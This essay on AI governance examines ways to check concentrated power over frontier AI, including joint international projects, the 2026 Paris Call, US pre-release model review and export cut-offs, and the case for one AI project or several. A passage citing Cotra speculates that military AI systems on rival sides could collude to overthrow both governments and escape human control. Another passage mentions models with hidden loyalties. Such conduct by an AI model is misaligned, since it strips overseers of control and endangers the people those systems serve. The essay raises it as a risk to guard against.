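States could build frontier AI together instead of limiting each other's projects. Forethought has proposed a joint project modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and other countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Forethought thinks Intelsat is a better model for AGI than the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN, because AGI would be used mainly for business.

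Intelsat's members owned the satellites jointly, and their votes depended on how much they invested. The United States began with about 61 per cent of the votes. Important decisions needed the largest member's share plus at least 12.5 percentage points, so the United States could not make them alone, but the others could not outvote it. Under a later agreement, no member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up its own network.

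Joint ownership would constrain the members of an AI project less than it constrained the members of Intelsat. A country that left an AI project could keep a copy of the weights if they were on its territory, whereas a country that left Intelsat couldn't take a satellite with it. If all the data centres were in the United States, the other owners would depend on American goodwill however many votes they had. They could reduce this risk by placing some of the computing power abroad and encrypting the weights so that no member could run them alone.

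Aarne and Petrie suggest several other ways to share control. In one, states would do all frontier development in a single project and use flexHEG chips to check that nobody was running another. In the others, each country would keep its own projects but give other countries a veto or lasting access to its models.

| Arrangement | Who has the weights | Who decides | What happens if a member leaves |
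|---|---|---|---|
| Project modelled on Intelsat | The members jointly | Members, with votes based on investment | It may keep any copy it can run |
| Single international project | The project | Members, under rules they would have to negotiate | It has to start a rival project, which the others may detect |
| National projects with vetoes | Each developer | Every approving state, for large training runs | It has to make or obtain chips without the locks |
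| Access that the leader can't withdraw | The leader, with sealed copies on other states' chips | The leader | The others keep the copies they have |

Lasting access would be the easiest option for a leader to accept, because the leader would not have to reveal how its model worked or ask permission to build the next one. It would also protect other countries from a cut-off like the one in June 2026, but their copies would soon be out of date if the leader's AI was improving quickly. Vetoes would do more to stop a lead from growing, so a leader would resist them.

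A single project would end the race between its members but could become a new sole holder. It would also face the Baruch Plan's problem of who should concede first.

Countries that trail the holder could form a project without it. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and researchers from several countries, calls for pooling computing infrastructure, data and talent, according to the Paris Peace Forum (2025). A successful project would create another source of advanced AI, but it would not bind the holder.

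### What governments and companies have promised so far

In September 2026, 20 countries asked the United Nations to consider an institution that could set standards, help verify them and bring states together when AI reached certain levels of capability. The same day, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI, as Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*.

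The *Paris Call for AI Safety and Security* followed on 9 November. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway and the heads of ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, signed it, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the video meeting, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Risiken* reports, but neither the United States nor China signed. Google and Meta did not sign either, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

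ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes the commitments in some detail:

- Developers will publish their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, and have ways to shut them down. They will also strengthen their internal oversight.
- Governments will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders, and plan to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers.
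- Governments, developers and researchers will create a common framework for evaluating models, covering misuse and loss of control. The signers will publish results that aren't sensitive, improve warnings about serious incidents, and study a new mechanism for international cooperation.

The declaration is not binding, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told the outlet he had no objection to the text but that it would not work without regulators to follow it up. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French government's announcement gives no timetable or penalties. In Patell and Guest's terms, the signers have tied their hands only by risking their reputations.

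The promised evaluations and incident reports could make it harder for a company to hide dangerous behaviour by its models. But none of the reported commitments limits a signer's lead or requires it to share its best model, so Anthropic or OpenAI could keep them all and still become the sole holder. The government with the most power over both companies has made no commitments.

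## When do counterweights themselves entrench power?

The US government did not sign the Paris Call, but in 2026 it gained a great deal of control over the companies that build frontier AI. Many people wanted those companies restrained, but anyone strong enough to restrain them may be hard to restrain in turn. Power becomes *entrenched* when it is so secure that the people subject to it can no longer remove or limit it. A counterweight can begin to entrench power even if its creators meant well.

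### When a government takes control of a company

A government that feared a company might become the sole holder of frontier AI could nationalise it, but the government would then add the best AI in the world to the powers it already has. Nationalisation also gets easier as AI takes over the company's work. A government that seized an AI company today would still need its engineers, who could walk out, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023. If AI did most of the work, the company would keep running under its new owner even if the engineers left.

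A government can get much of this power without owning anything. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which called for a voluntary review of new models. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* outlines the procedure:

1. The National Security Agency measures a model's hacking ability in a classified test and decides whether the review covers it.
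2. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90.
3. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model next.

The order has no criteria for choosing the partners. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order also sets no limit on how long they can keep the model to themselves, so the public might never get it.

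The order includes a clause ruling out compulsory licences. Ten days after it was signed, the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off Anthropic's best models. A senior official told Politico that this was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and waited for approval before releasing the model to everyone on 9 July. The government also required actual licences. In late June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic that it no longer needed one to supply Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations, according to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

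Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls this a licensing system in practice. The center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the steps created it together, not individually, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same view. In October, Conner's article for the legal website Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), noted that the finished framework was still unpublished, so outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

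This reading is based on two companies' experience over a few weeks, and OpenAI may have had other reasons to cooperate. But a company that might lose its main product within hours would feel pressure to cooperate even without an explicit threat.

Conner gives hypothetical examples of how a president could abuse the power. The White House could approve the Republican Party, but not the Democratic Party, as a trusted partner before an election. It could also hold back one company's model while letting a competitor, perhaps one in which the president's family had invested, release its own. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, had warned in May that an administration able to block a company's revenue could extract concessions from it. Those concessions might serve the public at first and restrict free speech later.

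The large companies could gain as well. Just Security expects them to help write the rules and become trusted partners, while smaller competitors struggle to get in. A company that benefits from the system has less reason to challenge it in court, so the government's power and the companies' market position could protect each other.

### The safety case, and who reviews the government

Governments have good reasons to want these powers. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) acknowledges that they have reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses for decades. A model that can take over a hardened company network unaided seems to warrant review at least as much as encryption software does. Its developer also has a commercial reason to play down the danger. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights,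 considers the order useful because any workable compulsory system would need a government test of when a model has become dangerous.

Even harsh critics accept that the government may sometimes be right to intervene. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June cut-off arbitrary but says the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The dispute is mostly about who can find out whether a particular decision was justified, and reverse it if it wasn't.

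Courts have had little chance to do so. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, explains that export rules cover the transfer of an identifiable item, such as a file, and fit poorly with a service that people anywhere can use at any time. An essay in the Harvard Law Review adds that in May 2025 the Commerce Department itself scrapped the rule that would have created a control category for model weights. The order to Anthropic might therefore have failed in court, but Anthropic obeyed it, and the order ended in less than three weeks. Hoefer warns that a series of such decisions can come to work like a rule without public consultation.

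The public can't read the framework either. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested it under the Freedom of Information Act in August and later sued. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had reviewed a draft in July, and that the framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download. People whom the White House shuts out could therefore still use one of these, though it would be months behind the frontier.

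The government's own experts are in a weak position to object. The federal centre that tests AI models has $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Its officials now report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). This makes it harder for the centre to contradict the White House, though some people think it could also bring the centre more money and attention.

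That leaves Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November and have promised to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). From January, their committees can demand the framework. Changing the law will be harder, because overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, and Democrats have about 259 and 56.

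The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes a law to govern orders that suspend a model. Before issuing one, the government would have to produce a written finding of broad, continuing harm and send it to congressional committees within 48 hours. The order would end after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence. Companies would know the criteria in advance and could appeal.

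The June shutdown lasted 19 days, so the 30-day limit would have made no difference. The written finding might have, because Anthropic and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders argued that other available models could do the same things as Fable. But under the proposal, the federal testing centre would make that finding, and the check would be much weaker if the centre took instructions from the White House.

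### When a coalition wins

States could also unite to stop a sole holder and end up dominant themselves. Amodei wants the United States and its democratic allies to achieve "predominance" in powerful AI so that they can contain autocracies. Amadori and colleagues describe a version of this plan by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Once the coalition was clearly going to win, it would offer China and other rivals a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs if they accepted limits on the spread of the technology. The rivals would then depend on a promise that the coalition could break with few consequences.

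Members of the coalition might have reason to worry too. In a Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, Tom Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of the economy. If larger trading blocs grow faster, 51 of them can eventually make the other 49 economically irrelevant by trading only with each other. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the other 25. If this continues with the smallest possible majority each time, the group shrinks from 26 to 14, 8, 5, 3 and then 2. Someone who joined the original 51 would have about a 4 per cent chance of being one of the last two.

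People who foresaw this might prefer that nobody start, but refusing is safe only if enough others also refuse. A group of 51 can still form unless at least 50 of the 100 people stay out, and anyone who stays out alone gives up their place to someone else.

Fear of later splits might not protect outsiders even if everyone thought ahead. Suppose each of 100 people will join a breakaway group only if that group would be safe from another split. A group of two is safe because neither member is a majority, but a group of three is not, because two can abandon the third. A group of four is safe because splitting it would take at least three members, and a group of three would itself split. By the same reasoning, the only other safe sizes up to 100 are 8, 16, 32 and 64. The fear would therefore stop a coalition of 51, but 64 people could outgrow the other 36 and then stay together. Real countries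 are not equal in size and can't plan this precisely, but the example shows that fear can hold a coalition together without making it any less dangerous to outsiders.

Davidson gives four reasons why a coalition might go ahead anyway. Its members might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do. They might share an ideology, such as democracy, that no smaller group could use as a reason to break away. AI might help them make promises they couldn't later break. Or the "coalition" might be a single country, whose government could stop half its economy from breaking away. Davidson finds the shared ideology and the single government most convincing.

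Shared ideology looks less reassuring after June 2026, when the United States cut off its democratic allies along with everyone else. The United States accounts for roughly half the output of the bloc it forms with those allies. If AI raised that share even slightly, the United States could outgrow them without needing a partner. The allies' best protection would be to keep something the United States needs, or to hold part of the coalition's computing power and models themselves.

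Amodei compares armed democracies to an immune system, which people need but which can turn against the body. He sees no way to resist autocracies except to match and surpass them, so he would accept the risk and limit what democratic governments may do with AI. His argument is serious if someone will dominate anyway, because a group of elected governments would probably be easier to restrain than one dictator. It is much weaker if the race itself makes domination possible. A coalition could reduce the danger by admitting any country that accepted its rules.

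### When blocs balance each other and repress their own people

Amodei worries that AI could create a world like the one in George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where three superstates fight an endless war that none of them can win, and each keeps its own people in fear and obedience. Several powers might have AI good enough to stop the others from conquering them, while each used its AI against its own population, which would have nothing comparable. Nuclear deterrence and threats of sabotage could work perfectly in such a world, and they would even help the regimes by discouraging foreign intervention.

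A balance of power between states doesn't have to lead to repression. During the Cold War the two blocs deterred each other for decades, and most of western Europe was democratic while eastern Europe was not. But governments in both blocs needed soldiers, workers and police officers, and future governments might need far fewer of them once AI can do those jobs.

Amodei would therefore have democracies use AI for national defence except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He would ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright. Existing law may not be enough, because it would probably be constitutional for the US government to record every conversation held in public. Until recently nobody could have listened to so many recordings, but AI could transcribe them all and work out who was loyal. He also wants an international taboo on the worst uses,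 some of which he would treat as crimes against humanity. A taboo might restrain governments that care about their reputation, but those most likely to use these tools may care least about it.

His proposal that democracies use their intelligence services to weaken autocracies from within could also make matters worse. It might help dissidents, but it would give those regimes a real foreign threat to justify more surveillance.

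Cotra raises the possibility that AI systems on opposing sides could cooperate against the governments they serve. If the American and Chinese armed forces both relied on AI, developers would probably have trained the two systems in broadly similar ways, and both might have learned to resist human control. The systems could cooperate even if their goals differed. Suppose each could achieve half its goals by helping the other remove both governments, and none by remaining obedient. Each would then gain by cooperating, and the balance of power between the two countries wouldn't protect either one.

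This is speculation, and Cotra's example comes from the fictional scenario in *AI 2027*. The two systems would need a way to communicate, and each would have to trust the other not to betray it once the humans were gone. But the possibility weakens the argument that one AI system can always keep another in check. Armies could lower the risk by training their systems differently and by leaving humans in control of some weapons.

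### When defence justifies secrecy and surveillance

A laboratory that expects sabotage or theft will vet its staff, limit what each of them knows and punish leaks. These measures also make it harder for an honest employee to discover a plot and tell anyone. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a broader version of the problem, in which decisions about who may use frontier AI quietly move out of open politics as governments come to treat it as a security matter.

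Preventing misuse could justify much more intrusive measures. If drones could quickly find and kill anyone, Cotra thinks people might need AI surveillance and police drones to limit murder. If AI could persuade people of almost anything, they might need other AI to filter what reached them. Whoever ran these systems would know where everyone was and could decide what everyone read. Amodei notes that democracies normally have safeguards against turning their armies and spies on their own people, but that a few people with AI might get around those safeguards.

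Some secrecy is necessary, since publishing an attack on a cipher before people can replace it would help criminals. But governments don't need to hide everything about a dangerous technology. For decades, US export rules published the encryption strength and computer performance at which controls applied, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. De Mooy suggests doing the same for AI, so that companies would know which hacking abilities trigger a review without seeing the tests. Anthropic and OpenAI did something similar in December, when they announced they had found cryptographic weaknesses but withheld their methods.

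Surveillance can be narrower too. A city could track every drone in its airspace without tracking every person on the ground, and repairing software doesn't require watching anyone. Defending against persuasive AI is harder, because a filter has to read the messages it screens. People could choose filters from several independent suppliers, which would at least prevent one government or company from controlling what everyone sees.

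### One project or several?

Governments or companies can end a race most completely by merging their efforts into a joint monopoly, so that no member has to fear another will win. But then nobody outside the monopoly has comparable AI to expose or resist what the members do. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI, which could belong to a coalition of countries, might become a world government without anyone planning it.

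There is still a good case for a single project. Competing companies may neglect safety to release first, and Cotra accepts that keeping several of them level would leave less time for safety. More projects also mean more chances of a disaster. If each project had a 5 per cent chance of building a system that escaped control, and their failures were independent, the chance of at least one escape would be 23 per cent with five projects. But laboratories train their models in similar ways, and if all five had the same flaw, five projects would be little more dangerous than one.

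Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) makes the most detailed comparison between one project and several. Pooling all Western computing power might increase the lead over China, which would give the project more time to pause before building superintelligence. A single project would also have fewer security systems for thieves to break into and more government help in defending them. This could keep dangerous models away from terrorists and small states.

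Each of these benefits could disappear. China might merge its own projects in response, try harder to steal the American model, or blockade Taiwan. A very large project would innovate more slowly and have more buildings and staff to protect. Pausing would also be politically harder if the government had justified the merger as a way to beat China. Governments could get some of the same benefits by regulating several companies and requiring all of them to meet high security standards. Competition can also improve safety, because companies examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible.

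Merging the projects would almost certainly concentrate power. Forethought notes that there is only one president, so the fewer projects there are, the more closely each will work with the White House. Fewer outside experts would be able to detect a hidden loyalty in the model. A single project also wouldn't have to sell its best AI to keep up with competitors, so everyone else would have less access. The project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and the law could limit its lobbying and its control of the media. But a government could reverse these policies, whereas a company with competitors has to sell good products to survive.

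Great power may also change the people who have it. Critics of a single project have compared it to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which corrupts even those who want to use it for good. People behave well partly because they need the cooperation of others who can refuse it, and leaders who don't need anyone no longer face that pressure. The position would also attract people who want power for its own sake. Even if the leaders stayed kind, everyone else would live well only as long as the leaders wished. Having three projects instead of one would help, unless the three colluded.

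Forethought's best guess is that merging the projects would be harmful on balance, mainly by concentrating power, though it stresses its uncertainty. However, several American companies were close to the frontier in 2026, and this did little to restrain their government. When Anthropic refused two military uses of Claude, OpenAI took its place within hours. All of these companies are subject to the same export controls. Competition between companies protects customers and makes it harder for one chief executive to dominate, but it can limit a government only if some of the projects are in countries that government doesn't control.

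### Four tests for a counterweight

Before relying on any counterweight, people can ask who controls it, who can remove its controllers, whether its powers expire, and whether it would survive the crisis that created it. The table applies these questions to four of the arrangements above.

| Arrangement | Who controls it | Who can remove them | Do its powers expire? | Would it outlast the crisis? |
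|---|---|---|---|---|
| US review of new models in 2026 | The president and security agencies | Voters at the next presidential election, or Congress by impeachment | The public knows of no end date | Probably, since the government can reimpose controls |
| Atlantic Council's proposed law | The testing centre makes findings and the Commerce Department enforces them | The president, who is also the person most likely to misuse the power | Each order ends after 30 days without new evidence | The law would, but each order should not |
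| A winning coalition of democracies | The member governments | Voters in each country, but nobody outside | No | Yes, for as long as it stays ahead |
| A single Western project | Its managers, and probably the White House | Whoever its founding law names, if they can still enforce it | Only if the law says so | Yes, unless others catch up |

An expiry date doesn't guarantee that a power will end. In November 1979 President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran. Such an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed this one every year for more than four decades. Requiring new evidence, as the Atlantic Council proposes, is better than a date alone, and a vote by people the president can't dismiss would be better still.

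The right to remove leaders matters only while somebody is strong enough to enforce it. A parliament may have the right to dismiss the head of a joint AI project, but it would have to do so before the project's AI ran the police. After that, outside help may be the only remedy, and a joint monopoly would leave nobody outside the project able to provide it.

Some limits should last, however. An emergency power over a company should expire because a government may abuse it, but a limit on weapons or very large training runs protects people only while it is in force.
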